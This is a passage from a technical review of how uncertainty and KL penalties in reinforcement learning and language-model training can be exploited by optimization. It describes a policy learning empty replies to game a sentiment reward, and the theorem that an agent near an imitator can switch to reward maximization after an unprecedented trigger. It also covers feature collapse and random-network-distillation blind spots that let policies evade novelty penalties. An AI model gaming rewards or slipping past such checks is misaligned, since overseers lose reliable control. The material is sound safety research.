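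These correlations come from a fixed set of pairs that nobody had optimized against the judges. Afrin and Shihab study best-of-32 searches, which are closer to the setting of interest. In one audit, four reward models from three families had an effective size of only about 1.5. Using four models instead of one reduced the overstatement of the winning response's quality by about a third with one response generator and nearly half with another, but the loss in quality relative to the best available response fell by only 10 to 16 per cent. Both measures use another reward model as the standard of quality.

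A second audit used grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. Averaging five reward models picked a correct answer on 12 of 120 test problems (10 per cent), and adding a disagreement penalty raised this to 13 (10.8 per cent). A correct answer was available on about 37 per cent of the problems, so there was plenty of room to do better. No aggregation rule, including one designed to model shared errors, clearly beat the plain average. However, the generator was a very small language model that solved only 3 per cent of items, so the audit could easily have missed a modest benefit.

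The answer check is a good anchor because it doesn't depend on a learned judge, but most tasks have nothing like it. With a single noisy anchor, the noise enters every judge's measured error and can't be distinguished from error the judges share. In a simulation, an anchor with noise of variance 1 raised the measured error variance of the judges' average from its true value of 0.625 to 1.63. Using two anchors with independent noise brought the estimate back to 0.62, because the noise cancels in the covariance between the errors measured against each anchor. But real anchors may not be independent or even roughly consistent. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

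Certifying that the shared error is low also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that needs no Gaussian assumption. With 80 pairs of responses, the guarantee was valid but so loose that it ruled nothing out, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Estimating an average correlation, as Hossain and colleagues do, takes far fewer labels but provides no guarantee about the responses a search will select.

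### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models commonly use another penalty, which keeps the trained policy π close to a base policy β that predicts what people would write. The usual measure of the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖β), which is the average of log(π(x)/β(x)) over outputs x drawn from π. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the trained policy always does something that the base policy does with probability p, the divergence is log(1/p), so behaviour with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 gives a divergence of about 10 nats.

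This penalty is also a learned score, because the base policy is a model fitted to records of human behaviour. A policy that stays close to an imitator may not stay close to the people it imitates, a problem that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, while the imitator and the trained policy both take it 1 per cent of the time. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero. The people's divergence from the imitator, which imitation training keeps small, is about 0.01. But the policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action that they never take.

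The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues is more worrying than one per cent of bad behaviour, which might be tolerable, because it allows a policy to pursue reward almost without restraint. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. The prior weight of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in the program that expresses it, and the imitator predicts with the weighted mixture of the hypotheses that fit the records.

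Suppose the imitator has studied a help desk's staff, and the records contain no message in Welsh. One hypothesis is that the staff always answer helpfully. A rival is that they answer helpfully until the first Welsh message and from then on do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. The rival is absurd, but its program is only Δ bits longer, where Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a search for a high-reward policy. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. Both hypotheses predict every recorded action identically, so no number of records without Welsh can change the ratio of their weights.

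Every hypothesis has a rival of this kind. When a Welsh message finally arrives, the rivals together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and the imitator gives reward-maximizing behaviour at least that probability. The agent can imitate the staff without penalty until the message arrives. If it then switches to reward-maximizing behaviour, its total penalty is at most Δ bits, however long it keeps running. If Δ were 20, for example, the limit would be about 14 nats.

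More data helps little, because simple unprecedented events, such as the clock reaching a certain round number, become rare extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. KL divergence is not an unusually bad choice either. If the limit is on total variation distance instead, the best policy within it raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

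Ensemble disagreement is too low when all the members make the same error with high confidence. The KL penalty is too low for almost the opposite reason. The imitator has justified uncertainty about what the staff would do, so it assigns some probability to actions the staff would never take.

Both arguments show only that exploitation is possible. The identification proof shows that a harmful shared error could exist without being detectable from the scores, and the imitation theorem shows that there is a high-reward policy that incurs little penalty. Neither gives the probability that gradient training finds such an error or policy. The ideal imitator is also uncomputable, so its relevance to neural networks needs separate evidence.

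### An experiment with a language model

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model. A trained policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the base policy. The reward was a small classifier's rating of how positive each student reply was. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because either the reward outweighed it or the policy learned nothing, so the researchers built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

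With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which the classifier scores at a neutral 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fits more replies into the conversation. Most of the penalty came in the first few turns. Once the transcript showed a pattern of empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost nothing to the penalty. With 10 nats, the policy did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as a judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89 per cent of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85 per cent.

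Doubling the length of the conversation halved the average divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the smaller budget and rose for the larger one. Low average divergence per token therefore gives little reassurance, because one early switch can determine everything after it.

This is good evidence that a small budget can allow a large change in behaviour, but weaker evidence that the imitator was at fault. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from has a teacher who keeps silent like this, but they did not measure it. They also acknowledge that one step of the theory remains untested. The theorem relies on reward maximization itself having a short description, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. They did only seven training runs and discarded one because it had learned too little.

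Other neural imitators fail in the opposite direction. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, fitted networks to demonstrations of robot control, with each network predicting a mean action and a variance. Away from the demonstrations, the predicted variance collapsed towards zero. The KL penalty for a given departure from the mean is inversely proportional to the variance, so it became enormous there and pulled the policy towards mean actions that were poor. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from the data, made learning faster and more stable. The imitator in the theorem is uncertain wherever it lacks data, but a real network may not be. A more faithful estimate of uncertainty helped Rudner and colleagues' robots learn, but it also creates the gap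 that Cohen and colleagues describe.

### A pessimistic imitator and its price

Cohen and colleagues propose regularizing towards a different imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses give two actions the probabilities (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The imitator then takes the first action with probability 0 and the second with probability 0.4, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.6.

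If the true description of the trusted people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the trusted people, so it can never do what they would never do. If the threshold for entering the set is low enough, the true description stays in it with high probability, provided it was among the original hypotheses.

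That proviso brings back the problem of shared error, because taking the minimum over several models protects against a mistake only if at least one of them does not make it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

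The method is also intractable as defined, and nobody has tested it on a language model. It keeps the agent close to human behaviour, which limits how far it can surpass people. It also needs someone to answer its questions. The earlier work proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the questions must become rarer, but this may happen slowly. For example, a probability of t^−0.34 at step t satisfies the condition and still produces about 14,000 questions in the first million steps.

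In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use the same open-mindedness to make the agent safer. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their Bayesian agent also considers it possible to receive a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards from familiar behaviour, the agent has much to lose, so it avoids novel schemes whose outcomes it cannot predict and can hand control to a mentor. In the help-desk example, the Welsh message that allowed reward-seeking would give this agent a reason to be cautious.

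## Tests of novelty scores: unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Distance and density scores do not depend on disagreement between models, so an error that several models share does not by itself make these scores too low. Their weakness is feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one.

### How a score loses a direction

A novelty score computed from a network's features h(x) for an input x has the form v(h(x)), so two inputs x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′) get the same score for any function v. A better density estimate cannot separate them, and a larger λ scales both scores equally.

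Feature collapse happens because training shapes features for one task and doesn't reward keeping other information. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network trained to separate cats from dogs. By its last layers, a mouse has nearly the same features as a cat because the task didn't require distinguishing them.

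Suppose the walking robot's input consists of two numbers, its speed x and the twist of its torso y. The robot never twists in the dataset, and the network learns features that depend only on x. A distance score computed from these features cannot change with y. Suppose also that the reward estimate wrongly rises by 2 for each unit of twist. The slope of the penalized reward along y is then

2 − λ × 0 = 2

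for every λ. Gradient training keeps increasing the twist, and the penalty stays exactly where it was when the robot stood straight.

Partial collapse is harmful too. If the features keep a fraction c of any change in the twist y, a squared-distance penalty equals λc²y². The penalized reward, 2y − λc²y², then peaks at y = 1/(λc²). With λ = 1, training stops at a twist of 1 if c = 1, but at 100 if c = 0.1.

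None of this happens unless the reward or value estimate responds to y. If the value network used the same collapsed features as the score, it would give the twisted and the straight robot the same value, and training would have no reason to prefer twisting. The danger is greatest when separate networks produce the value and the score, as is common in offline reinforcement learning. (For language models, some scores use the reward model's own features, which changes the problem.)

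### Collapse in toy data and image classifiers

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues illustrated the effect in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two round clusters of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and one point far from both clusters in the plane landed on top of one of them in feature space. A network with constraints on its layers preserved the points' relative distances.

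Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features, so its uncertainty grows only with distance in feature space. The training objective even encourages these features to collapse. Once the fit to the data has settled, training reduces the remaining term, the log determinant of a matrix of similarities between training inputs, which falls as the features move together or line up.

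Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two such methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether their uncertainty separated those photographs from pictures of house numbers. The AUCs were 0.50 (no better than chance) and 0.88 without constraints, and both rose to 0.96 with them. Classification accuracy differed by only about two percentage points, so it did not reveal the collapse. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints because the unconstrained versions also used a different architecture, without residual connections.

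Later results suggest that the architecture accounts for part of the gain. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* fits a Gaussian to the features of each class after training and uses the density as its score. In two networks without residual connections, the densities of familiar inputs (handwritten digits) overlapped with those of unfamiliar ones (clothing images). A residual network with spectral normalization separated them. When Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated the test, a residual network reached an AUC of 0.99 with or without spectral normalization. A network without residual connections reached 0.93, which rose to 1.0 when the score used an earlier layer, before the features had collapsed.

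They choose that layer by comparing the variance of features within each class with their total variance. Because this comparison needs only familiar data, the method is easy to apply to existing networks, but the comparison can miss a direction along which those data never vary, such as the robot's twist.

### The two-sided distance condition

The proposed cure is to make features preserve distances approximately. A network is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for all inputs,

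L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit prevents collapse. L₁ corresponds to the fraction c in the robot example, taken in the worst direction. The upper limit keeps small input changes from causing large jumps in the features, which would make the network generalize badly.

Designers try to meet this condition with residual connections and spectral normalization. A residual block adds its input to the output of a learned branch g, giving x + g(x), so the original information has a direct path forward. Spectral normalization limits the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If these limits ensure that g never enlarges a distance by more than a factor L below 1, the branch cannot cancel a difference that the direct path carries:

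‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖x − x′‖.

The same argument gives an upper limit of 1 + L. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks* (Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, 2024) describes existing residual designs in these terms. The limits multiply across a stack of blocks. If L = 0.9, one block may shrink a distance to a tenth of its original size, and ten blocks may shrink it to 10⁻¹⁰ of that size. The last column below shows the result of putting the guaranteed fraction into the formula for the robot's twist, with λ = 1.

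| Limit L for each block | Fraction of a distance guaranteed after ten blocks | Largest twist the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | about 1 million |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |

The guarantee in the bottom row is valid but too weak to be useful. A small L gives a useful guarantee, but each block can then do little more than copy its input. Real networks may preserve distances far better than these worst cases, which require every block to shrink the same difference as much as it can. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on how training turns out.

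Kinoshita and Toyoizumi measured how far a network can fall short of its maximum allowed slope when that limit is enforced layer by layer. They limited several networks to a slope of 50 and fitted them to a function with a sudden step, where a network should use all the slope it is allowed. The spectrally normalized network reached 33 per cent of its limit. Their own design, which sets the upper and lower constants for the whole network directly, reached 99.9 per cent. It also raised the AUC for telling clothing images from images of letters from 0.90 to 0.96. However, they set the lower constant to 0 in that test, so the improvement doesn't show that a guaranteed minimum distance helps.

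### Why the guarantee does not cover the networks in use

*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports two gaps between the theory and the networks researchers apply it to.

The theory requires L to be below 1, but most implementations allow values between 3 and 6 because these work better. The lower bound 1 − L is then negative and therefore uninformative. Even L = 1 permits the branch g(x) = −x, which cancels the input completely. Current software still exceeds the theoretical limit, with *probly* using a bound of 6 for one of the best-known methods of this kind.

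The other, more basic gap is that image networks reduce the number of dimensions as they go, and no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz. If a network turns n numbers into m features, with m smaller than n, then at any input where it is differentiable there are at least n − m independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features unchanged to first order. Following such directions in many tiny steps leads far from the original input while the features barely change. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* cites this analysis to support the claim that spectral normalization makes networks bi-Lipschitz, but the analysis proves that this is impossible for networks that reduce dimension.

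Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for why the methods still detect odd images well. Convolutional networks reduce dimension by dropping pixels, which loses fine detail but can keep broad patterns of light and dark. Natural images differ mostly in these broad patterns, and under certain conditions residual blocks preserve the differences. In tests on clothing images, the branch g never enlarged such differences when L was below 1. With larger limits, or with no normalization, this still held for at least 85 per cent of the pairs tested at every block. Networks therefore rarely map different natural images to nearly the same features, even when they have no guarantee against it.

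The researchers then deliberately searched for collapse. Their algorithm starts from a real image. It repeatedly takes a random step and removes the part that would change the features' distance from their starting point, so the image changes more and more while its features stay almost the same. The search succeeded on standard networks, even when the researchers allowed only changes to broad patterns. It failed for broad patterns only after they inserted filters between the blocks to remove fine detail, and these filters reduced accuracy considerably.

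This result matters for uncertainty penalties because policy training is more like the search than like a test on natural images. Gradient training on r − λu steers the policy away from directions where u rises steeply and moves it further in directions where u is flat. The analogy is limited because the algorithm could change every pixel freely and did not have to improve any reward, whereas a robot affects its camera image only by moving.

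### Detecting odd inputs and predicting errors

A penalty has to be large where the estimates are wrong, and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) evaluated methods that obtain uncertainty from one pass through a single network, which takes less computation than an ensemble. They tested whether the uncertainty score separated a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones as images became noisier, blurrier or darker, rather than whether it identified unfamiliar images.

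| Score | AUC on corrupted small photographs | AUC on simulated driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian process on constrained features | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| The classifier's own confidence | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The feature-density score comes from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, where it detected pictures of house numbers about as well as an ensemble (0.979 against 0.977). On driving scenes with changing daylight and rain, it was slightly worse than chance at predicting errors. Postels and colleagues suggest that features contain information unrelated to whether an answer is correct, so they can change without affecting accuracy.

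They also varied how strongly each method constrained its features. If the constraint were the reason for good uncertainty estimates, a stronger one should improve them. They found a clear benefit only for a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input. For a method that penalizes gradients to preserve distances, results were worse when the constraint was stronger.

Even when the features preserve distances, a faulty layer on top of them can also make the uncertainty estimates wrong. Van Amersfoort and colleagues fitted a curve to data with a gap. One popular approximation to a Gaussian process was suitably uncertain in the gap when trained on 1,000 points. When trained on a million points, none of them in the gap, it became as certain there as near the data.

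### Scores trained on control data

In robot control, the inputs are usually joint positions and torques rather than images, and the dataset often mixes several behaviors. In *DARL*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023) built a small test in which the state and the action are each a single number. In the dataset, an agent moves either right, with actions near 1, or left, with actions near −1. A good novelty score should therefore be high for actions near 0.

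A score based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and measures how much the output varies, was about the same everywhere. An ensemble's score identified unfamiliar states but was wrong about unfamiliar actions. An autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each input and uses the reconstruction error as its score, gave high scores to actions beyond the two groups of recorded actions but not to those in the gap between them. None of the three scores tracked how far an action was from the recorded ones. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to recorded actions from a simulated hopping robot. The dropout score barely changed, and the ensemble's score did not detect small amounts of noise.

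Their alternative passes each state-action pair through a random network with residual connections and spectral normalization, then measures the pair's distance to the nearest recorded pairs in feature space. Random network distillation also uses a random network, but that method's mistakes depend on how a second, trained network generalizes. The distance score was high in the gap and detected noise that the ensemble missed. Policies trained with it matched or beat earlier methods on most of the simulated locomotion datasets.

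Those returns are weak evidence that the score withstands optimization. Zhang and colleagues use the score to decide how many of the highest value predictions to discard, rather than subtracting it directly. The policy is also trained to copy the recorded actions, which keeps it near the data even if the score fails. On the datasets with expert behaviour, a version without the adaptive discarding already performed at expert level.

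The score also has fewer than ten features, so the usual distance guarantee cannot apply to larger inputs. One benchmark is a robotic hand whose actions consist of 24 numbers. With nine features, there are at least 15 independent directions in which small changes to an action do not affect the score. A noise test would hardly reveal this. If the features were a simple projection onto nine of the 24 dimensions, a random change would still keep 38 per cent of its squared length on average, so random unusual actions would still score as unfamiliar. But if a policy's value estimate rises in one of the directions that do not affect the score, the policy could move its actions that way without increasing the penalty.

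### Searching against a distance-aware score

Recent papers describe parts of this problem. *ATLAS* (2026) points out that two feature spaces can have equally well-behaved overall distributions but preserve quite different relations between states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a model of the environment often predicts a familiar-looking state from an unfamiliar input. A score computed only from the predicted state would miss this, so the paper's method scores the current state's features together with the action. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes how a planner that searches in feature space concentrates on action sequences for which the learned error is favourable.

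*Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) trains a distance-based score on recorded state-action pairs, with uniformly random actions as contrasting examples. The random actions train the network to recognize most unfamiliar actions, but they will seldom fall in a small region where it wrongly scores unfamiliar actions as familiar.

The closest thing to a direct test uses no neural features. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) simulates the start-up of a chemical reactor. At every step, an optimizer tries several hundred actions and picks the one with the highest μ − κσ, minus a small penalty for abrupt changes. μ is a Gaussian process's prediction of the return, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ is the weight on σ. The Gaussian process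 works on the measurements themselves, so no network can give different measurements the same features.

The researchers compared two versions that differed mainly in how similarity between inputs fades with distance. They performed almost identically on held-out data, where both explained about 98 per cent of the variance and had 95 per cent intervals that contained 94 per cent of the outcomes. Under search with κ = 0.5, however, one version kept the reactor within the range of the data after start-up. With the other version, the reactor typically spent all of that time outside the range at every tested κ from 0.5 to 2, but stayed within it almost throughout at κ = 3.

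In the straying version, with κ = 0.5, σ was about 200 at the chosen actions and below 30 at recorded ones, so the score correctly flagged the chosen actions as unfamiliar. But their predicted return was 200 to 400 higher, and the extra penalty was only about 0.5 × 170 = 85. At κ = 3 the extra penalty is about 510, which outweighs the higher predicted return. This is the case in which the weight is too small, and it shows that we can't tell from accuracy on held-out data how large the weight must be. The two versions also differed in some training details, and Chan and colleagues chose κ using the same simulated noise they used to report the results.

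The same experiments include a learned novelty score, an autoencoder that compresses nine inputs to four numbers. With a critic made of decision trees, adding this penalty cut the number of failed start-ups from 4 in 15 to none. With the straying Gaussian process and κ = 0, all 15 start-ups failed without the autoencoder. All 15 also failed with it, but now the reactor overheated out of control. In unfamiliar states this Gaussian process gave every action the same value, so the autoencoder largely determined which action was chosen. Picking the actions it rated most familiar did not bring the reactor back to familiar conditions. When its weight was multiplied by 10,000, 13 start-ups still failed. The optimizer appears to have found errors in the novelty score, but the failure counts alone cannot confirm this. In a state far from the data, every available action may have had a high score,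 and the optimizer would then have picked the one with the lowest score.

No one appears to have trained a policy against a distance-aware neural score and then compared the score with the true error on the inputs the policy chose. This direct test would need a fixed set of odd inputs as a control, since those are easier to flag than the inputs a search finds.

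## Tests of novelty scores: random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) gives a network an arbitrary prediction task and uses the prediction error as the novelty score, rather than measuring distances between features. A blind spot can therefore appear wherever the network predicts well without having seen similar data.

### How a predictor can be right about inputs it never saw

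The predictor f learns to match the outputs of the target network g, whose random weights never change. Training minimizes the loss

L = average of ‖f(s, a) − g(s, a)‖² over the dataset.

The novelty score of any pair, recorded or not, is f's squared error on that pair, which should be high wherever f has to extrapolate. Offline methods usually train f first and keep it fixed while the policy trains, although refitting f on states the policy visits is a possible countermeasure.

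Sometimes f extrapolates correctly, which gives an unfamiliar action a low score. Suppose each action is a single number, the recorded actions lie between 0 and 1, and g is the straight line g(a) = 2a + 1. If f learns this line from the data, it also gives the right answer, 11, for the unrecorded action a = 5, so the score there is zero. If g bent outside the data so that g(5) = 4, the same f would produce a score of (11 − 4)² = 49, even though the action is equally unfamiliar.

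Real target networks have many outputs, and f must match all of them for the score to be zero. But the outputs all come from one random network, so if its architecture tends to produce smooth functions, f may extrapolate most of them well. Researchers call this overgeneralization.

### Can RND recognize unfamiliar actions?

Rezaeifar and colleagues considered RND a natural choice for their offline penalty, but it performed poorly. To see why, they replaced the actions in recordings of a simulated two-legged walker with random actions, actions from other states, or noisy copies of the originals. RND scored the replacements much like the recorded actions. An autoencoder that reconstructs the action given the state was far better at separating recorded actions from replacements, so they used its reconstruction error as the penalty. They suggested that RND might suit images and discrete actions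 better than continuous control.

Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test on recordings of the same walker and got the opposite result. RND did about as well as a 25-network ensemble. They searched the earlier project's code for an explanation and found only one difference, a predictor with two fewer layers than its target. A predictor that is too small cannot reproduce the target even on the dataset, so familiar actions also get high scores and are hard to tell apart from unfamiliar ones. However, the earlier paper did not list the settings behind its published results, so Nikulin and colleagues could not confirm that this was the cause.

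A predictor larger than the target carries the opposite risk. The original RND method for video games used a larger predictor, but Nikulin and colleagues found that in control tasks such a predictor "can sometimes overgeneralize", and they gave the two networks similar sizes. A test with random and noisy actions easily detects a predictor that is too small, because even the recorded actions get wrong scores. The same test can miss overgeneralization if the affected actions are rare among the random ones.

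### A penalty that the policy could not minimize

Although RND passed this test, policies trained with it still did poorly. Nikulin and colleagues found a problem other than blind spots by removing the value network. The policy was then trained only to minimize the novelty score and, through a standard entropy bonus, to keep its actions varied. RND is designed to give recorded actions the lowest scores, so the policy should have learned to imitate them.

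The experiments covered several designs for the target network on three datasets, with three runs each. With the usual design, which joins the state and action into one input, the policy's actions kept much higher novelty scores than the recorded actions. The policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones during training.

These policies chose actions far from the data, and the penalty correctly gave those actions high scores. In a blind spot, the scores would have been low. There was no reward to outweigh the penalty, so the high scores show that training failed to find the low ones. A larger penalty weight would not have fixed this, because it makes the penalty's slopes steeper without changing their direction.

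A small example with four states and two-dimensional actions shows how this can happen. Nikulin and colleagues plotted the direction in which the score falls fastest at each point. With the usual design, these directions were noisy and pointed towards the recorded actions only in a small area around them. They were smooth and correct everywhere with a design called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which the network processes the action and the state rescales the result:

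output = γ(s) × h(a) + β(s).

Here h(a) is a list of internal features, and the state determines the multipliers γ and offsets β. In the experiment without a value network, FiLM was the only main design that let the policy reach low scores, and the policy then imitated the recorded actions.

That result is also mild evidence against easily reachable blind spots, because a policy that minimizes only the score could settle on any low-scoring action, and this one settled near the data. But no reward estimate pulled it towards overvalued actions, so it may never have searched where a blind spot would do harm. A smooth penalty would also make a blind spot easier to reach if one existed.

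### Returns with the repaired penalty

The full method, SAC-RND, adds the FiLM target to a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic. Nikulin and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. It averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 84.4 to 85.7 for three ensemble methods and 73.6 for the best method without an ensemble. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, it averaged 76.6, compared with 83.6 for the best ensemble method. A million training updates took about 20 minutes, whereas an ensemble of 500 value networks needed about seven hours.

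The average score also depended on how the predictor combined the state and the action, ranging from 67 to 100 on six datasets with the FiLM target. The penalty weight mattered too, and its best values on the locomotion datasets ranged from 0.1 to 25. Nikulin and colleagues chose the weight separately for each dataset and estimate that good results require trying at least five policies in the real environment. Someone who cannot test policies there would probably get lower returns.

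### Scores that do not match the amount of data

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes two inconsistencies in RND. Before training, some inputs already have much higher scores than others because the two random networks happen to differ more there. After training, the scores do not closely follow how often each input occurs in the data. Ideally, an input that occurs n times would have a score proportional to 1/√n, as in classical methods that count visits. The second problem matters more for an offline penalty, which uses only the trained score.

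Their method, distributional RND, uses several fixed random targets and trains the predictor on a randomly chosen one each time an input occurs. After n occurrences, the best prediction is the average of n random picks. If the targets' outputs for this input have mean μ and variance σ², the expected square of that average is μ² + σ²/n, so

(f² − μ²)/σ²

equals 1/n on average. Suppose the targets output 1 and −1 equally often. After four occurrences the expected square of the prediction is 1/4, whose square root is 1/√4. The final score combines the square root of this estimate with the squared distance between the prediction and μ.

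In tests on 100 random datasets, the new score's average divergence from the ideal 1/√n pattern was 0.048, compared with 0.095 for RND. But the derivation treats each input separately, while a network's prediction for an input absent from the data depends on how it generalizes. If the network predicts μ for that input, both parts of the score are zero, so the score can miss a new input even with more targets.

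Policies trained with distributional RND scored 3.4 points higher than SAC-RND on locomotion and about 15 points higher on AntMaze. However, Yang and colleagues took the SAC-RND figures from a later paper by SAC-RND's developers, who reported a much lower AntMaze score than in their original paper. Compared with the original figures, the locomotion gain is only 0.8 points and there is no AntMaze gain. The original results came from four runs per dataset and the later ones from ten, so random variation may explain part of the difference.

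### Why the score does not depend on the size of the error

RND looks very different from an ensemble, but Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that the two measure the same thing in infinitely wide networks. In that limit, a network that starts as the random function f₀ and trains on inputs X with labels Y ends up as

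f(x) = f₀(x) + A(x)[Y − f₀(X)].

The weights A(x) measure how strongly each training example affects the prediction at x. They depend on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's output at another.

All members of an ensemble have the same A(x) and Y and differ only in f₀. Their disagreement is therefore the variance of

f₀(x) − A(x)f₀(X).

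In RND, the labels are the target's outputs g(X). Substituting them and subtracting g(x) gives the predictor's error,

[f₀(x) − g(x)] − A(x)[f₀(X) − g(X)].

This is the same expression with f₀ − g in place of f₀. If the predictor and target have the same architecture, f₀ − g has twice the variance of f₀, so half the expected squared error equals the ensemble's variance.

Neither formula contains the labels Y. Suppose the dataset contains a single action with a value of 10, a new action has A = 0.9, and f₀ has a variance of 1 at both actions and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The ensemble's average prediction for the new action is 9, and its variance is 1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² = 0.19, whether the action is worth 9 or 0. If it is worth 0, the penalty must have a weight of about 47 to cancel the error, but that weight would also reduce a correct estimate of 9 to about zero.

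An RND score therefore measures how far an input is from the data according to the network's kernel. It works as a penalty to the extent that errors grow with this distance. Where the true value changes sharply close to the data, the error can be large even though the score is small. Zanger and colleagues also construct a target for which the RND error follows the exact Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network, but that posterior's variance doesn't depend on the labels either.

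Their results extend to the usual form of RND, with K outputs. Half of RND's average squared error has the same probability distribution as the variance of K + 1 separately trained networks. The chance that a given input's score is less than half its expected value is therefore 26 per cent with four outputs, 0.8 per cent with 32 (the number used in SAC-RND), and below one in a million with 128. Because a policy searches over many inputs, it can find such low scores even if they are rare. Adding outputs takes little compute and removes these chance low scores, but it does not help where the expected score is itself too low.

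It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary networks. The kernel stays fixed in the infinite-width limit, but a finite network learns features, so its kernel changes during training. An ensemble's features then depend on the task's labels, while RND's depend on the random target, so the two scores can diverge. For instance, if twisting is irrelevant to the task, the ensemble's features may stop representing the robot's twist while the RND predictor's features still represent it. The theorem also assumes that all ensemble members have the same labels, which is not true of value networks that bootstrap from their own estimates. SAC-RND also departs from the exact equivalence because its predictor and target have different architectures.

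Zanger and colleagues checked the result using two-layer networks, ten training points and three-dimensional inputs. The difference between RND's errors and the ensemble's variance shrank sharply as the networks became wider. This supports the mathematics, but the test setting is much easier than a robot dataset.

### Choosing a target that is harder to extrapolate

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, use similar mathematics to explain when RND overgeneralizes. In their analysis, the predictor's kernel determines the weights A(x), and the target's kernel determines how closely the target's outputs at different inputs are related.

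With one recorded action and a target whose outputs have a variance of 1, the expected score at a new action is

1 − 2Ac + A²,

where c is the correlation between the target's outputs at the two actions. (This simplified version leaves out the predictor's random starting function.) With A = 0.9, a smooth target with c = 0.9 gives a score of 0.19. A target that varies quickly, with c = 0.1, gives 1.63. The new action has become much easier to recognize although neither the data nor the predictor's kernel has changed.

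For larger datasets, Jeong and colleagues divide the target's variation into patterns that the predictor finds easy or hard to learn. If a pattern has strength θ in the predictor's kernel and the target has variance q along it, the error that remains after training is proportional to

q × (ε/(θ + ε))²,

where ε is a small constant that limits how closely the predictor fits the data. With ε = 0.1, only about 0.01 per cent of the target's variation remains for an easy pattern with θ = 10, against 83 per cent for a hard one with θ = 0.01. A target that varies mainly along easy patterns therefore leaves little error to use as a score. Ordinary RND is prone to this because its networks usually share an architecture. The formula applies strictly to errors on the training inputs, so it explains the mechanism but does not guarantee high scores elsewhere.

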